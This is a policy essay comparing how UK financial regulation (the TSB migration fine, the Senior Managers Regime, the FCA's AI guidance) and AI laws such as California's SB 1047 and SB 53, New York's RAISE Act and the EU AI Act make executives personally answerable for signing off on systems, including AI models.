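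In an earlier case under the general conduct rules, the two regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 in 2018 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. In 2023 the FCA found that he had also recklessly approved a letter from Barclays that misled the regulator about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. It decided to ban him from senior posts in the industry and fine him £1.8 million. In 2025 a tribunal upheld the ban and cut the fine to about £1.1 million.

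Staley's case was about deterring a false statement, because he knew the facts about his own friendship. Abarca, by contrast, seems to have believed what he signed.

The number of open investigations could mean that managers face a real prospect of scrutiny, or that regulators find these cases hard to finish. Being investigated for years is unpleasant, and the threat of it may influence managers even if they never hear of a fine. But an open investigation does not establish misconduct, and the count is from 2022, so the total may have changed.

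### TSB's move to a new platform

TSB, a British retail bank, had about 5.2 million customers at the time and ran on computer systems belonging to its former parent, Lloyds. The Spanish bank Sabadell, which made a takeover bid for TSB in 2015, wanted to move TSB onto a new British version of Sabadell's own platform. Sabadell's IT companies, together known as SABIS, would build, test and run the new platform.

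TSB hired Abarca as chief information officer that October. Until then he had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company, so he would have to judge the work of a supplier he used to run. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) lists his responsibilities, which included designing and managing the migration and answering for the bank's relationship with SABIS under the PRA's outsourcing rules. He also owned the risk register entry for the migration making the bank's systems unstable.

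TSB had planned to migrate in November 2017. By September it was clearly not ready, and Abarca played a key part in the decision to postpone. The new plan had 15 guiding principles to reduce risk, but it also fell behind. In January 2018 the bank's risk staff warned that migrating in April would depart from three of those principles.

TSB also had warnings about its supplier, SABIS. The bank had moved a few services early, including its mobile app and cash machines, and each group it moved had problems. A report by Abarca and other executives in October 2017 found that some incidents came from defects that testing had missed. SABIS relied on 85 other companies, with which TSB had no direct contract for this work. Also in October, the board received a report that the bank still could not understand its full exposure to risks in the services SABIS would provide.

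TSB had detailed procedures for assurance. Each executive had to answer a grid of questions, file the supporting evidence in a virtual data room and attest in writing that their department was ready. External consultants wrote more than 40 reports, and the risk and internal audit departments gave their own opinions. All this fed into a 972-page memorandum recommending that the migration go ahead. The executives' attestations were identical, except that Abarca's had an extra paragraph about SABIS.

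### One paragraph about the supplier

The evidence for that paragraph came together over two weeks in April 2018.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 April | SABIS asks its four most critical suppliers to confirm that they are ready |
| 5 April | With three replies in hand, SABIS writes to Abarca that it is confident, although some tests are unfinished |
| 10 April | The fourth reply arrives, on the day the board meets to decide whether to give up its fallback option |
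| 17 April | SABIS finishes the outstanding tests; Abarca dates his attestation |
| 18 April | The board receives the 972-page memorandum |
| 20–22 April | TSB migrates |

All but one of the confirmations came with caveats about unfinished tasks or tests. SABIS wrote that it felt "comfortable" that the remaining tests would find no cause for concern, so its letter was partly a prediction. In his paragraph, Abarca wrote that SABIS was prepared and had confirmed it would have met its obligations by the migration. He added, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon," but did not explain why or attach the letter. The letter was in the data room but not in the board's papers, so the directors relied on his word.

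The data moved successfully, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed on the new platform, and the disruption affected all 550 branches. TSB could not realistically go back to the Lloyds system. The problems eventually affected about 1.9 million customers, and the bank took until December to resolve everything.

### The checking that the PRA expected

The PRA accepted that a bank can rely on a supplier, but it expected Abarca to find out whether this supplier deserved it. He should have:

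- made sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS's ability to do the job, particularly after the early services ran into trouble;
- established which preparations SABIS and its suppliers had completed, as opposed to those they expected to complete, and obtained further formal assurance before the decision;
- checked whether SABIS had critically examined its suppliers' confirmations and had proper control over their testing;
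- considered whether he could rely on the letter without further investigation or challenge.

On the last of these, the Bank of England's news release said that Abarca had not given enough thought to whether he needed to investigate further before assuring the board that SABIS was ready. He could not defend himself by saying that the suppliers' contracts complied with the outsourcing rules. The PRA held that senior managers "cannot outsource their responsibilities", and that a bank must actually carry out the oversight its contracts promise.

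The PRA based the fine on his income from TSB in the tax year before the migration:

15% × £777,356.86 ≈ £116,600

A 30 per cent discount for settling early reduced this to £81,620. The PRA found no personal profit from the breach and made no finding that he had acted deliberately, recklessly or dishonestly. It did not ban him. It had already fined TSB £18.9 million for its own failings.

Under a perjury clause, Abarca would probably have faced no penalty, since nothing in the case suggests he knew SABIS was unready. The reasonable-steps standard made him liable even though he signed honestly, because he had passed on somebody else's assurance without testing it. A chief executive might do the same with an AI-written safety file.

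But this comparison makes the regime look a little better than it is. Abarca had plenty of warning, and the supplier, SABIS, admitted in its letter that some tests were unfinished. A chief executive given a clean, internally consistent safety file produced by AI may see no such caveat. The PRA also concluded only that Abarca's failings contributed to the disruption, not that better questions would have prevented it. The direct causes were mostly faults in configuration, capacity and coding. More assurance from SABIS might have exposed them, or might only have led to a more confident letter. Because Abarca settled, no tribunal tested the PRA's reasoning.

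The PRA also investigated because the migration went wrong in public. If it had gone smoothly, probably no one would have read the same paragraph in a 972-page memorandum. A manager who skips the checks therefore usually gets away with it, which weakens the incentive to do them.

The PRA criticised Abarca for his own actions and failures to act. Macfarlanes also wondered whether regulators would hold a senior manager liable for misconduct by subordinates, which the case left open.

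### What managers say about their own behaviour

The PRA evaluated the regime in 2020, partly by surveying firms. The great majority of those surveyed said it had improved individual behaviour.

Australia's comparable regime, the Banking Executive Accountability Regime, began with the largest banks in July 2018. A broader Financial Accountability Regime replaced it for banks in March 2024 and extended to insurers and pension funds a year later. Executives have accountability statements and must take reasonable steps to prevent certain kinds of harm, and their firms have accountability maps. The original scheme relied less than the British one on fining individuals, and more on disqualifying them and making banks hold back part of their bonuses for years, so that the banks could cut the bonuses if something went wrong.

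Elizabeth Sheedy and Dominic Canestrari-Soh studied the Australian regime, relying heavily on accounts from people who worked under it. They found signs that executives had become clearer about their responsibilities and more careful about risk. If this is right, assigning responsibilities clearly may produce some of the effect that people usually credit to the penalty. However, a royal commission was publicly questioning Australian bankers while the regime came in, and watching that might have made any banker more careful.

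Self-reports are still useful because an executive knows whether she has started asking for a second opinion before approving a project, which outsiders usually don't know. Interviews can also reveal side effects that a researcher would not have thought to measure, such as managers demanding more paperwork to protect themselves.

Executives have little reason to tell a regulator that personal accountability has not made them more careful. Even honest executives can report only that they ask more questions, because they don't know how many errors they still miss. They also cannot easily tell whether a scandal or a change of chief executive would have made them more careful anyway. To show that the regime improves checking, researchers would need records of what managers examined and sent back, ideally with comparable managers outside the regime, and a way to count the faults that got through.

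### Less paper, same liability

The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (April 2026) reported on 58 consultation responses, many from financial firms and their trade associations. A significant majority wanted to remove the yearly certificates for junior staff from the statute. Large firms described thousands of individual assessments a year, and several respondents thought the certificate had become a formality that added little to what they had already documented. A small minority said it reinforced a culture of accountability below senior management.

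These are also self-reports, and the respondents would save money if the government agreed with them. They do not contradict the 2020 survey, because a firm can reasonably think that naming one person to answer for its IT makes her more careful, even if it thinks signing the same form about 4,000 employees every year has no such effect on anyone.

The government and the regulators want to halve the regime's administrative burden. The main proposals are to:

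- remove the certificates from primary legislation and let the regulators design a replacement;
- let firms notify the regulators of some senior appointments after their own assessment, instead of always waiting for approval;
- repeal the detailed statutory provisions on statements of responsibilities, leaving the regulators to set requirements in their own rulebooks;
- repeal the statutory requirements to report breaches of the conduct rules and to train staff in them.

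Most of this requires a new act of Parliament, which the government has promised only when there is time. The package would keep the duty of responsibility, and managers whom a firm appoints by notification would face the same obligations as other managers.

The change to statements of responsibilities could matter more than it seems. The case against Abarca started from documents that made him responsible for the migration and the SABIS relationship. The regulators can keep requiring such documents through their own rules. If they did not, cases would be much harder, because a regulator would first have to establish who was responsible.

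### On the hook for a model that changes weekly

British regulators have no separate rulebook for AI in finance, so they rely heavily on this regime. Firms were content with that at first. Respondents to a consultation summarised in the Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023) thought existing governance arrangements, including the Senior Managers Regime, were enough to deal with AI's risks.

According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury in January 2026 for a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. The FCA had told the committee that individuals within firms were "on the hook" for harm that AI caused to consumers. The committee wanted to know what that meant in practice, and asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how consumer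 protection rules apply to AI and what level of accountability and assurance the regulator expected.

That same month, the FCA launched a review of AI in retail finance under Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, and asked what reasonable steps would look like for a model that changes weekly. Brusnahan reported in *CFA Institute calls for greater clarity from FCA's AI approach* that the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, had asked the review for clearer definitions of "reasonable steps" and "meaningful oversight".

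Abarca's case shows why an AI model that changes every week is hard to sign off. The PRA criticised him for not getting further formal assurance in the thirteen days between SABIS's letter and the board meeting. With a model that changes weekly, a thirteen-day-old test report describes a version the bank no longer uses. A manager could ask for new tests after each change, but she could hardly read them all carefully. She would have to judge the testing process instead, and decide which changes were big enough to need her attention.

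### Where the Mills Review saw strain

The FCA's *Mills Review*, published in July 2026, sorted uses of AI into five levels by how much the human still does and assessed how well the Senior Managers Regime works at each.

| Human role | Division of work | Assessment of the regime |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | A person uses AI as a tool | Works effectively |
| Collaborator | A person and AI work together | Works effectively |
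| Consultant | AI recommends and a person decides | Works effectively, but the person may need to challenge the output |
| Approver | AI prepares and a person authorises | Increasing complexity, because oversight is harder |
| Observer | AI acts within limits and a person monitors | Pressure point, because real human control is hard to demonstrate |

Mills thought it would remain clear who was accountable even at the last level, but that person would find it harder to exercise any control. He saw a danger of a gap between the outcomes of AI decisions and anybody who could meaningfully have influenced them. A regulator could still find a name on the responsibilities map, but might struggle to say what that person should have done differently.

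The boundary between the third and fourth levels is less firm than the table suggests. An executive who reads an AI-written risk assessment and then decides whether to launch a product seems to be taking advice, as she might from a consultant. But if she has no other source of information and no time to question the assessment, she is in practice authorising what the AI prepared. Her level depends on how much independent judgement she can exercise, which an organisation chart won't show.

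Mills also saw an advantage in personal liability. If firms raced to adopt AI, they might treat fines as a cost of growth (the old worry in *Dotterweich*), and making individuals answerable could restrain them. He added that future models might be less opaque and that better tools for testing them before and after release could help managers take reasonable steps. Both are possible, though a manager who relies on an automated testing tool must decide how far to trust it.

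The review recommended that the FCA clarify how the regime applies as AI becomes more autonomous, partly because respondents had suggested that clearer guidance would give firms more confidence to adopt autonomous systems. Guidance written for that purpose may explain what managers must do while also reassuring them that little is required.

### The guidance arrives

The committee got its guidance more than two months before the deadline, when the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026) on 19 October. It collects examples of good and poor practice from the FCA's work with firms. It contains 20 short case studies, according to *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The case studies create no new requirements, and the FCA intends to update them as the technology changes.

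The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the FCA considers it good practice for senior managers to take reasonable steps to understand and reduce the AI risks in their own areas, and to seek information and expertise when needed. The FCA wants human oversight to be meaningful rather than a box-ticking exercise. It also found that some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding who would oversee them, and that when problems emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate them or challenge decisions.

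Some of the examples are relevant to the weekly model. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026), which covers the guidance and its launch speech, reports that poor practice includes failing to adapt monitoring as systems change. The FCA also wants "continuous, conditional assurance" for AI agents, which suggests that one approval at launch will not be enough. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises firms to be ready to explain who oversees each model day to day and who is ultimately accountable for deploying it.

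A manager who followed this sensible advice would be better protected than Abarca was. But "take reasonable steps to understand" the risk mostly restates the legal test. It doesn't specify how much a manager must understand about a system that its own developers cannot fully explain, or how often she must review it. In a November opinion piece for Investment Week, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, Rundle (2026) complained that the findings explain little about what the regulator expects.

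The FCA has some reason to be vague, because a fixed list of checks would soon go out of date, and managers might complete it and stop thinking. A flexible standard can cover failures that nobody predicted, but a manager may not learn what it required of her until a regulator reviews her conduct after an accident. Meanwhile, lawyers are working from older cases. Addleshaw Goddard, writing before the guidance came out, thought that past enforcement over IT migrations already implied that senior managers must consider carefully how their own departments would use new AI tools.

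The regime also covers only financial firms. Mills noted that companies supplying AI models can influence customers much as banks do, but without equivalent obligations. The Treasury can place the most important suppliers under direct supervision, but only to oversee the resilience of the services they provide to the financial system. So if a bank deploys a faulty model, its chief information officer may have to show what she did to check it, while the developer's executive who approved the model's release has no such duty under the regime.

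## What have AI laws and bills asked executives to sign?

California came closest to requiring AI executives to sign under personal penalty. For much of 2024, drafts of its AI safety bill, SB 1047, included certifications under penalty of perjury. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, removed the perjury clause in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. The main laws that followed in California and New York penalize companies, as does the European Union's AI Act. Executives at the largest AI companies do approve releases, but mostly under their companies' own policies.

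### An oath about an untrained model

SB 1047 covered only very large models, roughly those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. No publicly released model had been trained with that much computation when Wiener was defending the bill in July 2024. He wanted the bill to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

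The April draft of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) let a developer make a "positive safety determination" before training a model. This meant the developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. The determination exempted the developer from most of the bill's other duties, but the developer had to explain the basis for it, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division.

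The draft required this explanation to be made under oath but did not specify who had to sign it. Developers without a determination had to file an annual certification of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior, but the clause requiring that certification did not mention perjury.

Chris Lengerich, founder of the startup Context Fund, objected in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* that nobody can know what an untrained model will be able to do. The California Chamber of Commerce complained of a "perpetual catch-22", in which a developer had to train a model to find out whether it was safe, but could not train it until it had determined that.

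The objection was partly right. The draft offered one way to judge an untrained model, by comparing it with a model that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities and was expected to be at least as capable as the new one. That would not help a developer trying to build the most capable model in the world. But the catch-22 was an exaggeration, because a developer had to swear only if it wanted the exemption. Otherwise, it could skip the determination, accept the bill's other duties and start training.

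The April draft would also have treated a developer that made a good-faith mistake in its determination as compliant if it reported the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other duties. But a developer could not rely on a determination that ignored reasonably foreseeable weaknesses in its tests, including any that another developer of a comparable model or the US government's AI Safety Institute had already identified. For example, a developer would have had little excuse for continuing to trust an AI grader after a competitor found that it missed dangerous answers. This was close to a reasonable-steps standard, although it applied to the company and not to the person who signed.

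By 5 June, the California Legislature had attached the penalty of perjury to the annual certification too. The June draft replaced the phrase "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "reasonable assurance", and added that this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Later that month, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed abolishing the exemption. In its analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), the committee found it confusing to ask developers to assess a model before it existed, and saw little sense in exempting some models from a bill that treated all models of that size as risky.

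Once the exemption was gone, a named officer had to swear the oath, which covered models the developer had already trained and released.

### The clause as it stood in July

The July draft, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), contained the fullest version of the clause. Each year, the developer had to submit "a certification under penalty of perjury of compliance with the requirements of this section". The signer was "the chief technology officer, or a more senior corporate officer". The certification had to include:

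- the nature and magnitude of the critical harms that the model might reasonably cause or enable;
- an assessment of the risk that the developer's safety protocol might not be enough to prevent them, even if everyone followed it;
- a description of how the signing officer had verified compliance, including the materials she reviewed, the testing behind the certification and contact details for any outside parties she relied on;
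- from 2028, the latest report by an independent auditor.

"The requirements of this section" obliged the developer to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, write and follow a detailed safety protocol, assess the model before release and put reasonable safeguards in place. The developer also could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An officer who certified compliance was swearing to some plain facts, such as whether the company had a written protocol, and to some difficult judgements, such as whether the remaining risk was reasonable.

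The requirement that the signer describe her own checking was the most useful for keeping her engaged. As with the first clause of the Sarbanes-Oxley certification, an officer can hardly be honestly mistaken about what she has read. If she had read only a summary but sworn that she had reviewed the full file, she would have been knowingly lying, and a prosecutor could have proved it without expert evidence about AI. However, the requirement set no minimum amount of checking. She could have truthfully written that she had read a two-page summary and spoken to one colleague, and the bill left it to the Frontier Model Division or the Attorney General to decide whether that was a problem.

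The clause also required certification after release rather than approval before it. The developer had to file its first certification within 30 days after releasing the model, and then file one every year while the model stayed in use. An officer who had doubts could refuse to sign, but by then the model might have been public for weeks. Knowing she would have to swear to the certification later might have led her to check more carefully before the release, but that would have depended on her thinking ahead and having the authority to delay the launch.

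The bill would also have required developers to let employees report safety problems anonymously inside the company, and to share each report at least once a quarter with the officers and directors whom it did not implicate. If an engineer had reported that the AI grader was unreliable, the chief technology officer would probably have received that report before her next annual certification, and could not easily have claimed that nobody had told her. This would have given a knowledge standard somewhat more force, but only for faults that an employee had noticed and reported.

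The Frontier Model Division would have reviewed the certifications each year, published a summary of its findings and advised the Attorney General on possible violations. The company would have faced civil penalties of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 per cent for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million in computing, the first penalty could have been up to $10 million. The officer would have faced California's ordinary punishment for perjury, which is two to four years in prison.

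### Could a developer go to jail for a mistake?

Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, organised a letter against the bill. The letter claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Other critics went further, and one claimed that the Frontier Model Division would be able to jail developers for the "thoughtcrime" of doing AI research.

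Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, called the claim about jail "categorically false". He wrote that perjury requires a knowing lie, so it does not cover good-faith mistakes, wrong predictions about a model's performance or harms that result from a model. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) agreed that a California court would be unlikely to treat a mistake as perjury.

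Wiener was right about the claim as Y Combinator made it. But in his reply he also conceded that the penalty would not have applied to an honest signer, however little she had checked. That limit reassured developers, but it also made the clause less useful.

Some critics made the better argument that an officer could not tell what she was swearing to. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cited the requirement for protections against misuse that were "appropriate in light of the risks". Leading researchers disagree about which protections are appropriate, so the article asked how a developer could declare under oath that it had them.

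The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) developed this argument in an August letter to Wiener. It agreed that he was "generally correct" in saying perjury requires purposeful conduct, but thought the bill's imprecise wording would still put officers in an impossible position. They would have to decide which risks to include and how to describe them, and might fear prosecution for leaving out a terrible but unlikely outcome. The firm also complained that no software developer had ever had to swear to a product's risks before selling it. That complaint was already out of date, because the July draft required the first certification only after release.

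Vague wording makes an oath more frightening to sign but perjury harder to prove. If experts disagree about whether a safeguard is appropriate, a prosecutor will struggle to show that the officer knew it was not. The main danger was probably fear rather than wrongful conviction. A cautious officer might have held back a good model, or spent time with lawyers instead of with the people who ran the tests.

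Andreessen Horowitz also predicted that lawyers would tell companies to list every conceivable risk, until the certification contained little useful information. It cited research on financial reporting that found analysts made worse decisions when companies disclosed more than a certain amount. That research is about investors reading company accounts, so it is only indirect evidence, but the prediction is plausible. Adding a risk to a list takes the signer almost no effort and protects her from the charge that she hid it. Finding out whether the risk is real takes much more work and could leave her worse off under a knowledge standard, because she would then know about the problem.

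In their exchange about perjury, Wiener and the firm did not discuss section 125 of California's Penal Code, which treats an unqualified statement of something a person does not know to be true as equivalent to a statement she knows to be false. A prosecutor could have tried to use the section against a chief technology officer who swore without qualification that her company complied but had read nothing. An honest belief that the statement was true would probably still have been a defence, and she could have reduced the risk by qualifying the statement or setting out what she had relied on. Even so, Wiener's assurance that only intentional liars were at risk was slightly too simple, and an officer with a careful lawyer might have checked more than a pure knowledge standard required.

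Brookings doubted that the perjury clause mattered much in practice, because intent is so hard to prove that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and convict even more rarely. It saw the clause mostly as a way to impress on people that they should tell the truth. Brookings also reported a worry that an ambitious prosecutor could misuse the clause, but thought an intentional lie about risks this large might deserve criminal punishment.

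### The August retreat

Wiener announced a set of amendments on 15 August. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, summarised them for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The amendments:

- removed the penalty of perjury, so that the bill created no new criminal liability;
- renamed the certification a "statement of compliance", and sent it to the Attorney General;
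- abolished the Frontier Model Division and gave its main remaining tasks to an existing state agency;
- limited civil penalties against developers to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety;
- replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout.

The final text, which the California Legislature passed at the end of August, kept the July draft's signer and nearly all of what she had to write. The chief technology officer or someone more senior still had to describe how she had verified compliance and what she had reviewed. The July draft had not specified who should sign the certification due within 30 days of release, but the final text required the same signed statement both then and every year.

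The signing officer had much less to lose, however, because none of the bill's penalties mentioned her. If she lied in the statement, the state would have had to rely on existing law about false documents, which Brookings described as California's standard civil liability for lying to the government. By August, California's legislators had chosen to set separate penalties in the bill for auditors but not for executives. Auditors could face civil penalties of up to $10 million in total for related violations.

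Limiting the company's penalties to cases of harm or imminent threat probably mattered more than removing the oath. Brookings called this limit the most significant amendment and reported that Anthropic had asked for it. The July draft would have let the Attorney General seek a penalty for a careless evaluation even if it had hurt nobody. Under the final bill, the state would mostly have had to wait for harm or an imminent threat, so close scrutiny would have come only after a failure, as in the TSB case.

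The final bill would have required developers to record their specific tests and results in enough detail for an outsider to repeat them, and to keep the records for as long as the model was available plus five years. If a model caused harm, an investigator could have compared the officer's written account of her checks with the evidence available to her at the time.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and so might give the public a false sense of security. The bill no longer contained the perjury clause, so the veto does not show how a governor would respond to one.

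### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

In both versions, the officer would have certified compliance with "the requirements of this section," but the August amendments changed those requirements.

The July version set requirements for how good a developer's safety protocol and tests were, but the final text changed these to requirements for how the developer behaved. In the July version, the protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk, and the developer had to identify tests and test results that would be enough to provide this assurance. In the final text, the protocol had to set out procedures that would satisfy the developer's duty to take reasonable care, and the developer had to take reasonable care in designing its tests.

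The July and August wordings differ when a test fails in a way nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Suppose an AI grader marks dangerous answers as harmless, although the developer had checked the grader sensibly and found nothing wrong. Under the July wording, the tests arguably did not provide reasonable assurance, so an officer who certified compliance would have unknowingly signed an untrue statement. Her statement could well have been true under the August wording, because the company had taken reasonable care.

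The August switch to reasonable care made the statement easier to sign honestly, but it would have done little to change an officer's risk of a perjury conviction, because an officer who did not know about a fault would already have been innocent under the July bill. The same amendments also removed the perjury clause, so no version of SB 1047 required an officer to swear that the company had taken reasonable care.

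Brookings thought that reasonable assurance was probably the more demanding standard, but that courts were more familiar with reasonable care, on which they have hundreds of years of precedents. It expected the change to reasonable care to produce somewhat less rigour and more legal certainty. The final bill also listed factors for courts to consider, including how the developer's protocol compared with those of its competitors and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. The bill called these factors relevant "but not conclusive", so a developer, like the tugboat owners without radios, could not have escaped liability just by showing that its competitors were equally careless.

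SB 1047 never gave the named executive a personal duty to check. The July version included a penalty for lying, and the August version still named an executive but placed the duty of reasonable care on the company. No court would have asked whether the officer herself had taken reasonable steps before she signed, which is the central question under the UK's Senior Managers Regime.

Another change received less attention. The July draft banned releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it "can cause or enable" a critical harm. The final text changed this to "will cause or materially enable". An officer certifying compliance with the final version would have vouched for less, because a model can be capable of helping with a weapon even if nobody is likely to use it that way.

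### California's second attempt has no signature

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on regulating frontier models. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was meant to implement their recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, and it took effect at the start of 2026.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes the law as much narrower than its predecessor and focused on transparency. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and has annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how far it involved outside evaluators. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its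 own models internally, every three months by default.

The committee's long list of duties does not require an executive to sign anything. The framework has to describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, but the company can choose who makes that decision. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement as well.

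SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. An honest statement can therefore break the law if the developer had no reasonable basis for it. In this respect, SB 53 is stricter than the perjury clause in SB 1047. If a company relies on a faulty AI grader when it publishes a claim that its model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons, it has to show in its defense both that everyone believed the grader and that believing it was reasonable.

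The penalty under SB 53 is small, and the company pays it. The legislature cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million per violation during the final negotiations. The smallest companies covered by the full set of duties have just over $500 million in annual revenue, so one maximum fine is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for them and far less for the leading developers. The worry in *Dotterweich* that companies may treat fines as a business expense applies here too. The executive who approved the claim does not personally risk a fine or a ban under the law.

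Each of California's two bills included one element of a strong certification regime but lacked the other. SB 1047's July draft required a named person to sign, but penalized that person only for lying. SB 53 requires developers to have a reasonable basis for what they publish, but makes no particular person responsible for ensuring that they do.

### New York and Europe

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach to SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. The developer can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

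Before a company sells a "high-risk" AI system, such as software for screening job applicants, the European Union's AI Act requires the company to draw up a signed declaration that the system conforms with the Act. The declaration must include the signer's name and position and indicate on whose behalf they signed.

The declaration must state that the company issues it under its "sole responsibility", so it places responsibility on the company rather than the signer, even though it looks like a personal certification. The signature helps to show that the document is genuine and that the company stands behind it. The Act sets fines for companies that break its rules but has no separate penalty for an employee who signs a wrong declaration on a company's behalf, although national fraud laws could still apply to an employee who lied. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet because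 lawmakers have delayed them.

The declaration does not cover general-purpose models such as Claude or GPT. The Act has separate rules for the most capable of these, and the European Commission has published a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show compliance. Companies that sign the code promise to assess severe risks, report on them to the Commission's AI Office and define who is responsible for managing them, including among their most senior managers.

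That last commitment resembles the UK's responsibilities maps. If a company follows it, an outsider should be able to find out which executive was in charge of a given risk. But the regulator cannot fine or ban that executive under the Act for failing to take reasonable steps. It can fine the company itself up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is a much more serious threat than California's $1 million, and it may lead boards to put pressure on executives.

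### Proposals in Washington

A federal framework from Representative Pramila Jayapal, which she has not introduced as a bill, would go further. It would have AI companies operate under charters and require quarterly certifications under penalty of perjury. California dropped a similar requirement for annual certification in 2024. More frequent certification would keep the evidence current, which matters when models change every few weeks, but it could also make signing routine.

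Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that includes prison terms.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in the House of Representatives, would require the lead auditor to sign. SB 1047 required signatures from both the lead auditor and an executive. There is a good argument for requiring the auditor's signature, because she is independent and her job is to test the evidence, while a chief executive has many other duties. The British rule on audit partners provides modest evidence that auditors are more careful when they sign by name. But the auditor does not decide whether to release the model. If only she has to sign, the executive can rely on a clean audit without looking further, even though the auditor may have checked only whether the company followed its own procedures.

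The heads of the leading American AI companies have recently signed only one document in public, the White House accord of September 2026. In it, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made promises about their companies' internal controls, audits and board oversight. An executive who broke these promises would face embarrassment but no legal penalty. A certification differs from a promise because it concerns something that has already happened, such as a test or a review, and somebody can check later whether it was true.

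### Who approves a release inside the companies

Without a law that requires an executive signature, the clearest statements of who approves a model are in the companies' own safety policies.

Anthropic's policy is the most specific because it gives the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of safety experts made recommendations, and the chief executive or someone he designated made the final decision. A board committee oversaw the process and could reverse a decision.

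Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls for a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough to deploy, when the model reaches one of the framework's thresholds for dangerous capabilities. An "appropriate" governance body, rather than a single executive, has to find the argument adequate before general release. A group may make better decisions than one busy executive, but it is harder to hold responsible because each member can assume that another has read the difficult parts. Microsoft's 2025 *Frontier Governance Framework* gives the decision to the executive officers in charge of the company's AI governance programme, or to their delegates.

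None of these policies creates a personal legal penalty for a bad approval. A company could still dismiss an executive or cut her bonus, and shareholders could sue if she misled them about safety, but those risks exist without the policy.

SB 53 gives some company promises legal force, because a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes under the law. If that framework required the chief executive to review every risk assessment, and the company released a model without that review, the company could owe a fine. (Anthropic publishes a separate framework for SB 53, so its *Responsible Scaling Policy* remains voluntary.) The possibility of a fine also gives companies a reason to avoid precise promises about who will check what, since breaches of those are easier to catch. Their lawyers may prefer to write that "appropriate personnel" will conduct a review.

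The table compares the main instruments as they stood in December 2026.

| Instrument | Signer or approver | Statement or decision | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, April 2024 draft | Nobody named for the oath | Why an untrained model could be exempt | Perjury | Superseded |
| SB 1047, July 2024 draft | Chief technology officer or more senior officer | Compliance with the safety duties, and how the signer verified it | Perjury for the signer; fines for the company | Superseded |
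| SB 1047, final text | Same officer | Same, with a duty of reasonable care | None specific to the signer; fines for the company after harm or imminent threat | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | No executive signature | Published framework and risk summaries | Company fine of up to $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Duties fall on the developer | Published framework and incident reports | Company fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
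| EU declaration of conformity | A named person, on the company's behalf | A high-risk system conforms with the AI Act | Company fines | Enacted; duties not yet applicable |
| EU code of practice | The company | Commitments on assessing and managing severe risks | Company fines under the AI Act | Voluntary |
| Jayapal framework | Certification every quarter | Certification to the government | Perjury | Not introduced as a bill |
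| FRONTIER Act | Lead auditor | Audit | Depends on the final text | Bill |
| White House accord | Heads of six companies | Promise of internal controls, audits and board oversight | None | Voluntary |
| Anthropic policy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The risk assessment is adequate and deployment can go ahead | No personal legal penalty | Voluntary |
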